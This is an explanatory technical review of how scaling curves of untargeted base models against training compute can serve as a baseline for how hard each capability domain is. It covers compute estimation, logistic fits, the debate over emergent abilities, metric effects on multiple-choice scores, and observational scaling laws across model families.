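# Scaling curves of base models as a baseline for how hard each capability domain is

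## What a compute-only baseline is and how it is read

A compute-only baseline estimates how good language models would be at some kind of task if nobody had trained them for it. Models improve unevenly across domains, so their programming may improve sharply in a year when their prose style barely changes. A domain can advance quickly because general-purpose training improves it with every increase in computing power, or because developers targeted it. To separate these causes, researchers take models that had no training aimed at the domain, plot their scores against the computing power used to train them, and fit a curve. If a later model scores above the curve, they attribute the excess to targeted work.

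Developers deliberately improve models in particular domains. *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* (Andrew Ng, 2025) describes how a leading laboratory improves a model in a chosen programming language or a niche of finance by gathering or generating large amounts of text for that domain and cleaning it. For tasks such as using a web browser, its researchers build simulated environments in which the model practises. In April 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy pointed out that programming and mathematics suit this kind of work because a computer can check the answers and use the results as a training signal, while writing and consulting offer no such clean measure (The Decoder, *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*). The Cambridge researcher Adam Hunt went further, suggesting that the early breadth of language models was a side effect of training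 on broad text and that recent gains have come where data and rewards exist (The Decoder, *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*). He put his confidence in this at only about 40 percent.

Comparing companies' models with one another can miss training effort that all the companies share. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) predicted each model's test scores from a single number for its overall capability. Several of Anthropic's Claude models beat the prediction on a programming test and fell short on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. But if every company worked hard on programming, the predictions would already reflect that effort and no model would stand out. This is why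 models that had no such training are of interest.

### From pretraining to a score

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each next token, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. The average prediction error on unseen text is the pretraining loss. Pretraining produces a base model, and any later training is post-training. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical sequence. Meta pretrained the Llama 2 base models on 2 trillion tokens, then turned them into chat models through fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from human preferences. A newer kind of post-training rewards answers that a program can verify. According to Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025*, developers used it mainly for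 mathematics and code at the end of 2025.

Raschka also describes mid-training, a late stage that keeps the pretraining objective but uses more specialised data. The method needs untargeted models, meaning that nobody chose their data or rewards to raise scores in the domain being measured. A model can be called a base model and still not meet this requirement if it has been through mid-training.

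The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, and a score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may follow a bare question with more questions instead of an answer. Few-shot prompting addresses this by putting solved examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt before the task. Unlike fine-tuning, which uses thousands of examples or more, it doesn't change the model's parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that few-shot scores rose faster with size than scores without examples. The choice of prompt can therefore change both the steepness and the height of a curve, so a fair comparison has to prompt every model on a benchmark in the same way.

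### Counting the compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that pretraining takes. The usual shortcut for it goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how the parameters should change, costs about twice as much again, or 4N. Over D training tokens the total is

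C = 6ND

Llama 2 7B has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 7e9 × 2e12 = 8.4e22 FLOPs (1e22 means a 1 followed by 22 zeros). *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the same figure. Llama 2 70B was trained on the same number of tokens, so its compute is ten times as large, 8.4e23. These two models and the 13B version form a model family, which is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe.

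The formula is approximate. It leaves out the part of the cost that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, and researchers disagree on whether to count the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that two of the best-known scaling studies counted differently. The approximation matters little on a logarithmic axis, where a 10 percent error in C moves a model by about a twenty-fifth of the distance between 1e23 and 1e24.

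### The curve

Scores have a floor and a ceiling, and against the logarithm of compute they tend to trace an S. The compute-only curve is the logistic version of that shape:

logit(s) = b × (log10 C − m)

Here s is the score as a proportion, and logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)) is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Guessing on a four-option test gives an average score of 25 percent, so the formula needs a score corrected for chance, s = (raw score − chance) / (1 − chance), which turns a raw 40 percent into 20 percent. *Sloth* (2024), a paper on predicting scores across benchmarks and model families, instead accounts for the chance score with an offset parameter inside the curve.

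The threshold m is the point on the log-compute axis where the corrected score reaches one half. The slope b is how much each tenfold increase in compute adds to the log-odds. If b = 1, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. Real slopes can be about this large. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used 809 models to estimate a slope of 0.79 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, though their sample includes both base and fine-tuned models.

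*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) derives why performance follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. Let L be pretraining loss minus the part that no model can remove. L falls as a power of compute, A × C^(−α). The chance of producing one correct token is about e^(−L), and if tokens are independent, the chance of getting a T-token answer entirely right is about e^(−LT). Plotted against log C, this gives a slightly lopsided S that leaves the floor faster than it nears the ceiling. Mertens and colleagues tried lopsided curves in place of the logistic and got much the same results.

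The derivation makes it harder to read m as the difficulty of a subject, because part of a threshold may come from the format of the test. Near the ceiling, halving the error rate means halving the loss, which takes roughly 90 times the compute on commonly used scaling estimates. By the same arithmetic, an answer twice as long needs roughly 90 times the compute to be correct equally often. Real tokens are not independent, so the true multiple is surely smaller.

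The slope also partly reflects how the benchmark was built. In the model of Ho and colleagues, which relates scores to capability instead of compute, the slope depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) fits a related model and calls the slope "discrimination", meaning how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A test with questions ranging from trivial to nearly impossible will show slow, steady progress even if models go quickly from failing to passing each question.

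Close to the floor, the logit also magnifies noise. In the Llama 2 paper, the base models Falcon 7B and MPT 7B score 26.2 and 26.8 percent on MMLU, a four-option exam in many school and university subjects. After the correction, their scores are 1.6 and 2.4 percent. At a slope of 1, the 0.6-point gap in raw scores would imply a 2.6-fold difference in compute, which is not a credible estimate.

### An invented example

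The numbers for the three domains below are made up. Each column gives the corrected scores of an untargeted base model trained with a given amount of compute.

| Domain | Slope b | Threshold m | 1e23 | 1e24 | 1e25 | 1e26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 23 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| B | 1 | 25 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| C | 2 | 24.5 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

Suppose a developer post-trains the base model at 1e24 FLOPs, and the finished model scores 0.79 in domain A and 0.73 in domain B. On the scaling curves, the base model already scored 0.73 in A but only 0.27 in B, so post-training added 6 points in A and 46 in B. Someone who saw only the finished model's scores would miss this difference and call the domains about equally hard.

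Points are a poor unit for comparing such gains, because gaining a point takes less compute near the middle of the S than near the top. Mertens and colleagues instead convert a gain of δ in log-odds into compute using M = 10^(δ/b), where M is the factor by which compute would have to grow to produce the same gain. For a gain from post-training, M is the compute-equivalent gain. In A, post-training raises the log-odds from 1.0 to about 1.3, which is equivalent to using about 2 times the compute. In B, it raises them from −1 to 1, which is equivalent to about 100 times.

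Domain C shows that a domain's difficulty depends on whether it is measured by threshold or by slope. At 1e24 FLOPs, the score is 0.27 in both B and C. With ten times more compute, it rises to 0.73 in C but only 0.50 in B, while with ten times less, it is lower in C than in B. Ranked by threshold, A is the easiest domain, then C, then B. Ranked by slope, C is the easiest, because going from 0.27 to 0.73 takes ten times the compute in C and a hundred times in A or B. C's score matches A's at 1e26 FLOPs and is higher beyond that. The slope also affects the conversion to compute. If post-training had lifted C from 0.27 to 0.73, the same 46-point gain as in B, the gain would have been equivalent to 10 times the compute instead of 100.

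Published scores can show the same crossing. Llama 2 70B used ten times as much compute as Llama 2 7B, so the difference in their log-odds is the slope. Touvron and colleagues report that the code score rises from 16.8 to 37.5 percent between the two models, a slope of about 1.1, and that world knowledge rises from 48.9 to 63.6 percent, a slope of about 0.6. The thresholds are near 2.5e24 FLOPs for code and 1e23 for knowledge. Knowledge is therefore easier by threshold, but code is easier by slope. These figures only illustrate the reading, because a line through two points always fits perfectly.

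### What the method has to assume

The method depends on scores following compute regularly, which they mostly do within a model family. Ruan and colleagues combined several benchmarks into one general measure of capability, and in families with a consistent recipe it rose in a straight line with log compute, with an R² above 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). The lines differ across families because some developers get more capability out of the same compute, a difficulty that their observational scaling laws address. Scores on single benchmarks follow compute less regularly. In mathematics, Llama 2 13B scores 28.7 percent, while the larger 34B model scores only 24.2 percent. The slope may not be constant either. Among major developers' models, Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 1.10 in the half with less compute and 0.47 in the half with more. Some skills also improve abruptly. The *International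 AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance rose sharply once people prompted models to work step by step.

The baseline also needs base models that were not targeted at particular domains, and leaving out post-trained models does not guarantee that. Ruan and colleagues restricted their main analysis to base models to avoid the complications of instruction tuning, but their set includes StarCoder and CodeLlama, whose developers trained them specifically on code. Developers of general-purpose models steer pretraining too. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a run of 6 trillion tokens in which general knowledge levelled off while code and science were still improving. The developers then cut the share of ordinary web text and raised the share of code and science. A curve fitted to base models from such runs will be too high in the targeted domains, so those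 domains will look too easy and the later contribution of post-training will look too small.

Mathematics may be a case of this. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, shared technical progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. The efficiency gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles was 186-fold, compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro. The researchers suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics, but the study's sample cannot show whether that happened before or after pretraining ended.

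Finally, the curve has to reflect the domain more than the training data, which is the method's weakest assumption. MPT 7B and Falcon 7B are the same size and score within two points of each other on commonsense reasoning and world knowledge, but on code MPT scores 20.5 percent and Falcon 5.6 percent. The inherent difficulty of programming is the same for both models, so the most likely cause of the gap is how much code each developer put in the training text.

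Beren, a machine-learning researcher who blogs under that name, suggests that this happens because a model learns the common patterns in its data first and rarer ones later, as its size and the length of training increase. Serious mathematics is rare in ordinary web text, so a model learns forum styles and celebrity gossip long before it learns mathematics. If developers fill the data with mathematics, a much smaller model will learn it. Beren doesn't think mathematics and code are objectively hard. He observes that good models often predict difficult mathematical text more accurately than a stranger's blog, because the structure of mathematical text makes it regular. He describes this account as a practitioner's intuition and says the details may be wrong. If he is right, the threshold for mathematics would be very different for a corpus of textbooks than for a corpus of gossip.

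## 2020 to early 2024: Curves for single tasks and the dispute over sudden jumps

The first broad set of compute-only curves came with GPT-3. Brown and colleagues trained all eight sizes of the model on the same 300 billion tokens, so compute rose in proportion to parameter count, from about 2e20 FLOPs for the smallest model to 3e23 for the largest. They gave every size the same tests without fine-tuning. The table shows few-shot scores, in percent, on four of these tests.

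| Test | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 7.0 | 16.3 | 26.5 | 32.1 | 42.3 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| Everyday physics (PIQA), corrected for guessing | 28.6 | 38.8 | 44.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 | 55.6 | 59.8 | 64.6 |
| Two-digit addition | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100 |
| Reading reversed words | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

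Trivia and two-digit addition have similar thresholds but very different slopes. Scores pass one half at about 1e22 FLOPs for trivia and 2e22 for addition. The log-odds on trivia rise by about 1.1 per tenfold increase in compute over the whole range, while the log-odds on addition rise at a rate of nearly 8 per tenfold increase between the 6.7B and 13B models. The slope for PIQA is only about 0.5.

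This difference affects how well the curves extrapolate. A line through the log-odds of the 125M and 6.7B models' scores, extended to 175B, predicts 90 percent on trivia and 39 percent on addition, but the actual scores were 71 and 100 percent. The trivia prediction is 19 points too high because the smooth curve flattens, while the addition prediction is 61 points too low.

Arithmetic was close to an untargeted skill. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17. They also found 2 of their 2,000 subtraction problems. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was calculating rather than recalling answers.

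A flat curve is harder to interpret. GPT-3 receives text as tokens that average 0.7 words rather than as individual letters, so its failure to reverse words may have more to do with tokens than with the difficulty of the task. Its curve was also flat on Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent, where guessing gives 50, and rephrasing the question didn't help. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. But Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5e24 FLOPs, scored above chance two years later without the changes Brown and colleagues had suggested. So a flat curve shows only that the threshold lies beyond the largest model tested.

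In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind drew conclusions about whole domains. They trained six models, from 44 million parameters to the 280 billion of Gopher, on 300 billion tokens each and tested them on 152 tasks. Scale helped most in reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language, and less in logical and mathematical reasoning.

This ranking has two limitations. Rae and colleagues chose the proportions of web pages, books, news and code in the training text to maximise scores on downstream tasks, so the training was partly targeted. They also scored most tasks by the probability that a model gave to each answer option, so the model could not write out its working. Wei and colleagues later reported that prompting a model to write out intermediate steps beats ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems, but only for models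 trained with at least about 1e23 FLOPs. Gopher was trained with 5e23, so part of its weakness in mathematics may have come from having to answer without intermediate steps.

### Tasks that break through

BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions, let researchers compare the shapes of many curves. According to the summary in *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of those authors, performance improved gradually and predictably on tasks that depend on knowledge or memorisation, but improved suddenly at particular scales on tasks with several steps or components and on tasks with brittle metrics.

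The creators of BIG-bench also defined a number for this, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, later reused:

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the change in the result from one model size to the next. The sign is positive if the model with the best result is larger than the model with the worst. The score is low for a curve that climbs evenly, because its typical step is large compared with its total rise, and high for a curve that stays flat and then jumps. For the GPT-3 figures above, the score is about 7 for trivia and 33 for two-digit addition.

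A score can jump suddenly because the task takes several steps or because the test uses a brittle metric, and the score alone doesn't show which. The dispute of the following years was largely about whether the jumps came from the tasks or the tests.

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a scaling curve, results stay near chance up to some amount of compute and then rise well above chance, so the rise can't be predicted from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of cases and listed the training compute of the first model to show each ability. The last column below adds the compute of the next smaller model in the same family.

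| Ability | First model to show it | Its compute | Next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying toxic comments | Gopher family, 7.1B | 1.3e22 | 2.5e21 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13B | 2.3e22 | 1.2e22 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 175B | 3.1e23 | 2.3e22 |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175B | 3.1e23 | 2.3e22 |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | Gopher, 280B | 5.0e23 | 1.3e22 |
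| Word in Context | PaLM, 540B | 2.5e24 | about 3e23 |

This list is too coarse to rank domains by difficulty. Rae and colleagues trained no models between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so an ability that appeared anywhere in that 40-fold range of compute would seem to appear at Gopher. The entries also mark the first visible success, whereas a threshold on the compute-only curve marks the halfway point. For example, the 13B GPT-3 solved fewer than 10 percent of three-digit problems, and the 175B model solved about 10 percent of five-digit ones. Wei and colleagues themselves warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data can lower it.

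"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also recognized that the choice of metric could make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. On six BIG-bench tasks, it measured the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers, which improved steadily among small models whose official scores were still near chance. It suggested that strict scoring could explain only part of the effect, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where models don't have to get a long answer entirely right.

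### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo went further and argued that most of the jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p^10.

| p | All ten tokens right (p^10) | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
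| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the exact-match score rises only from 0.1 to 11 percent. It then jumps to 60 percent as p reaches 0.95. The expected number of wrong tokens falls linearly with p throughout. A small test makes the jump look sharper. With 100 questions, a model with p = 0.5 would most likely get none right and appear to lack the ability completely.

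Longer answers also raise the threshold. In the derivation by Fogelson and colleagues, a model gets half of one-token answers right at a per-token accuracy of p = 0.5, but needs p = 0.93 to get half of ten-token answers right.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked this on four models from the GPT-3 and InstructGPT line, some of them post-trained. Exact-match accuracy on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition showed the familiar jump. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. With many more test problems, they also found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

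For models they couldn't query, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used BIG-bench's published results. Emergence appeared under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics, and two of those, exact match and a multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases that annotators had marked by hand. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those two metrics. In a more direct test, jumps by LaMDA, a Google model family, on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. The researchers also created jumps in image models, which had not been known for them, by choosing a strict enough metric.

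### Jumps that survive

The argument persuaded many people, but Quanta Magazine reported in February 2024 that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the notion of emergence. The most direct reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They tested models at intermediate points of training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, and measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score. All three stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, then improved. The last two are continuous, so rounding answers to right or wrong can't have produced this pattern.

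Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their definition, under which an ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. This suits a compute-only baseline fairly well, because loss falls smoothly with compute within a model family. But it doesn't show what the models learned at the point where the ability appeared. On MMLU, they may have learned the subject matter or how to answer a question by naming a letter.

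Later experiments favour the second explanation, at least for some models, and suggest that chance also plays a part. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small base model, with random values 80 times and continued training each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When MMLU made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required form. At 10 percent, one group of copies stayed near zero and the other scored at least 25 percent, the level of guessing. Above 20 percent, every copy scored around the guessing level or better. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B reliably reached that level with the 10 percent mixture.

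Zhao and colleagues also trained hundreds of tiny models of different sizes to add long numbers, varying only the random seed between runs of the same size. The seed sets the starting values and the order of the data. Some seeds gave smooth curves across model sizes and others gave abrupt ones. At a given size, runs tended to either succeed or fail clearly, and they still fell into two groups when measured by a continuous loss instead of accuracy. The share of runs that succeeded changed gradually with size. Average performance can therefore follow a smooth trend even when individual models differ sharply in whether they have learned the task. GPT-3 and Gopher had one run per size, so the exact location of a jump in their curves could be partly due to chance. Repeating runs of that size dozens of times is too expensive, and the evidence from tiny and partly reset models may not fully apply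 to them.

As of late 2026, the question is still open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as something to test case by case, by replacing exact match with a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing the solved examples, and looking for progress inside the model before the visible jump. The claim that has held up least well is that small models can never be used to predict a jump. Later work predicted some jumps by pooling results from many model families, and used fine-tuning to make others appear in smaller models.

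### Why wrong options matter

Multiple-choice answers are short, so p^10 can't explain why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied how these scores are calculated in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* For five model families and twelve benchmarks, they measured how closely the result for each question tracked training compute at each stage of the calculation.

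The calculation begins with the log-likelihood of the correct option, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that text out of everything it could write next. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between this log-likelihood and compute was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. Turning the logarithm back into a probability does not change the ranking of models, so a correlation measured by rank stays the same.

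The next step discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. This lowered the correlations, leaving only about 40 percent of the questions above 0.75. Computing a Brier score from the rescaled probabilities made little further difference. Computing accuracy, which is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, lowered the correlations again. The same order held in at least 82 percent of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic for every correlation measure the researchers used.

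A larger model can give the correct option more probability than a small model does and still rank a wrong option higher. In an invented question with four options, a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and each wrong option 0.01. A larger model gives the correct option 0.20 and the wrong ones 0.25, 0.03 and 0.02.

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.20 |
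| Its share among the four options | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model is ten times as likely to produce the right answer, but that answer's share of the probability among the options is the same. The model's Brier score is worse and it gets the question wrong, because it also gives one of the wrong options a much higher probability. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that this is common. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, but for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude. These shifts may not cancel out over a large test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only when one of them is nearly as probable as the right answer.

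*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) had already observed the same mechanism when it compared 12 BIG-bench tasks on which models improve steadily with 6 on which they improve suddenly. On those 6 tasks, accuracy rose sharply once the models' perplexity on general text (the exponential of their loss) fell below 8. At the same point, the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters began to distinguish the right options from the wrong ones.

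This weakens the advice to switch to a continuous metric. The Brier score is continuous, and it smoothed out LaMDA's jumps, but it still depends on the wrong options. The raw log-likelihood of the correct answer is the safest measure for a curve that follows compute closely, but it is a poor measure for ranking domains. Some kinds of text are more regular than others, as Beren observed of mathematics, so a higher likelihood in one domain doesn't necessarily mean greater ability there. Log-likelihood can show whether progress within a domain is steady, but accuracy is closer to what people want to know.

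### Answer formats that hide ability

Small models can also fail a test because of how they are asked for an answer. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) borrowed this idea from developmental psychology, where a child may know something but fail a task that also requires remembering instructions or explaining the answer. They tested 13 base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and asked for the same knowledge in an easier and a harder way.

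For digit-pattern puzzles and trick questions whose intuitive answer is wrong, the harder version required the model to write the answer, while the easier one compared the probabilities of supplied answers. For predicting the last word of a passage and judging grammar, the harder version used an explicit question, while the easier one measured the probabilities the model gave to the word or sentences themselves.

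The harder format generally lowered performance, especially for small models. This difference between small and large models was clearly significant for the digit puzzles and word prediction, barely significant for grammar (p = 0.046), and not significant for the trick questions. The Pythia family was an exception on the reasoning tasks, where the gap between the two formats hardly changed with model size. Hu and Frank suspect this is because Pythia had far less training data. The gap also shrank during the training of a single model, OLMo 7B, on the two tasks they tracked.

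If a harder answer format lowers every model's log-odds by the same amount, the threshold of the compute-only curve rises and the slope stays the same. If the reduction shrinks as models grow, the slope changes too. Suppose the log-odds of a right answer in the easy format are 0 at 1e22 FLOPs and 1 at 1e23, and the harder format lowers them by 2 at the first point and 1 at the second. They are then −2 and 0, so the threshold moves from 1e22 to 1e23 FLOPs and the slope doubles from 1 to 2 per tenfold increase in compute, although the models' knowledge is unchanged. If code is tested by asking for whole programs and history by offering four options, some of the difference between their curves will come from the formats.

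### From single tasks to domains

Single tasks have many sources of noise, so it helps to average over many tasks. *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) was an early regression from compute to benchmark scores across model families. According to the summary by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, it found that compute predicts aggregate performance but that individual tasks can be noisy. Gadre and colleagues reached the same conclusion that year. Both studies also found that nobody can reliably predict how a task will scale until at least some models do better than chance on it. Owen recommended backtesting, which means fitting the curve to one set of models and checking its predictions on others.

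GPT-3's results illustrate the difference. Its few-shot average on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, rose from 50.2 percent for the smallest of eight model sizes to 73.2 percent for the largest, with only one drop, of 0.7 points. On RTE, a SuperGLUE test that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the scores from smallest to largest were 52.3, 48.4, 46.9, 50.9, 56.3, 49.5, 60.6 and 72.9. One could not have told from the first six scores whether the models were learning anything.

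An average over all tasks is the most predictable measure but doesn't show how hard any one domain is, while scores on a single task reflect its domain but track compute poorly. A workable baseline would average a group of tasks from each domain, with answers of similar length and the same format throughout. It also has to leave out the part of the curve where every model is guessing. Even then, the average can mislead. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes benchmarks on which results for easy and hard questions move in opposite directions as models grow, so the total seems to stay flat.

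Few of the early curves meet these conditions. The contrast between knowledge and reasoning in the Gopher results and in BIG-bench is probably partly real, since it appeared across many tasks and several model families. But reasoning tests more often require several steps or an exact answer, both of which make a domain look harder and its progress look more abrupt. A curve through six or eight models from one family has too few points to separate these effects from a real difference between the domains, especially when the largest model used 13 or 40 times the compute of the next largest.

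## 2024: One scaling law across many model families

By 2024, developers had released hundreds of public models. Pooling them gives a scaling curve many more points than any single family can, but families differ in how much ability they gain from the same compute. The four base models below used nearly the same training compute, according to data Ruan and colleagues collected for their work on observational scaling laws. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, and HumanEval asks it to write short programs. Scores are in percent.

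| Model | Training compute | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 1.4e22 | 71.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-J 6B | 1.5e22 | 67.5 | 11.6 |
| BLOOM 7B | 1.5e22 | 62.0 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 1.6e22 | 39.3 | 28.7 |

The model that scores highest on HellaSwag scores lowest on HumanEval, and vice versa. A single regression of scores on compute, such as Owen's, has to treat these differences as noise.

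Ruan and colleagues proposed that models from all families share a few underlying capabilities, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. If so, a researcher can put capability on the horizontal axis instead of compute and fit a single curve to all the families. This is called an observational scaling law because it can be fitted to existing models, without training new ones.

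### Three equations

The hypothesis has three parts. For a model from family f with training compute C:

B_i = γ_i · S

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

logit(Y) = β · S + α

In the first equation, S is a short list of numbers representing a model's capabilities, and B_i is the model's score on an ordinary benchmark i. The dot stands for a weighted sum, so each benchmark score combines the capabilities with weights γ_i. In the second equation, each capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and each model family has its own slopes θ_f and starting levels ν_f. The third equation uses the same logistic curve as before to predict Y, the score on some harder task, from the capabilities. Ruan and colleagues write the equations for error rates, but using scores changes only the signs.

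Putting the second equation into the third gives

logit(Y) = (β · θ_f) log C + (β · ν_f + α)

This is the compute-only curve for one family. Its slope is β · θ_f, and its threshold is the point where the right-hand side equals zero. Families can therefore have very different slopes and thresholds on the same task. But β and α are the same for every family, so a researcher can estimate them from all the models at once.

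The third equation also doesn't use training compute, so it works for models such as GPT-4, whose developers never published that figure, as long as somebody has measured their benchmark scores.

### Principal capabilities

To find S, Ruan and colleagues gathered scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. Four test common sense or elementary science (HellaSwag, ARC Challenge, Winogrande and its multilingual version XWinograd). The others are MMLU, TruthfulQA, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems.

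They then used principal component analysis, which treats each model as a point in a space with eight dimensions, one for each benchmark. The first component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. The second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The first component alone accounts for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three for about 97 percent. If the benchmark scores were uncorrelated, all eight components would be needed to describe the models.

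Ruan and colleagues call these components principal capabilities. The first is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, so they interpret it as general capability. The second, which they call reasoning, emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. Because the components are at right angles, a high value on the second or third means a model is better at mathematics or code than one would expect from its general capability.

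These names are based on few benchmarks. The programming component depends largely on HumanEval, the only programming benchmark in the set. The researchers also left the scores on their original scales, so benchmarks with larger differences between models have more influence. They note that the analysis depends heavily on which models and benchmarks it includes.

Within a model family, the first component closely fits log compute (R² above 0.9), even for BLOOM, which was trained on multilingual data, and StarCoder, which was trained on code. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that the second and third components also tend to rise with compute within a family, but less regularly, and that only the first clearly rises with compute across families.

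Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that the first component is a stand-in for model size, not a capability. He also argues that principal component analysis fits the observed benchmarks too closely, because each component takes up as much variation as it can. His model estimates the effect of size separately and allows for measurement error in each benchmark, and it predicted unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately.

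The objection about size is only partly convincing. Kearns himself describes a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac. One general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in scores, but parameter count explained only a quarter of the variation in that factor. Compute might explain more, because it also reflects the number of training tokens. But general capability seems to depend on much besides size, including how well a developer chose the training data.

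### Llama-2-equivalent FLOPs

A capability score has no natural unit. To make it readable, Ruan and colleagues convert it into the compute that a reference family would need to do equally well. They usually chose Llama 2. The conversion takes three steps:

1. Fit the third equation to all the models. This gives every model a number P = β · S + α, its predicted log-odds of a right answer on the task.
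2. Take only the Llama 2 models, whose compute is known, and fit a straight line P = w log10 C + u.
3. For any other model, put its P into that line and solve for the compute: log10 C̄ = (P − u) / w.

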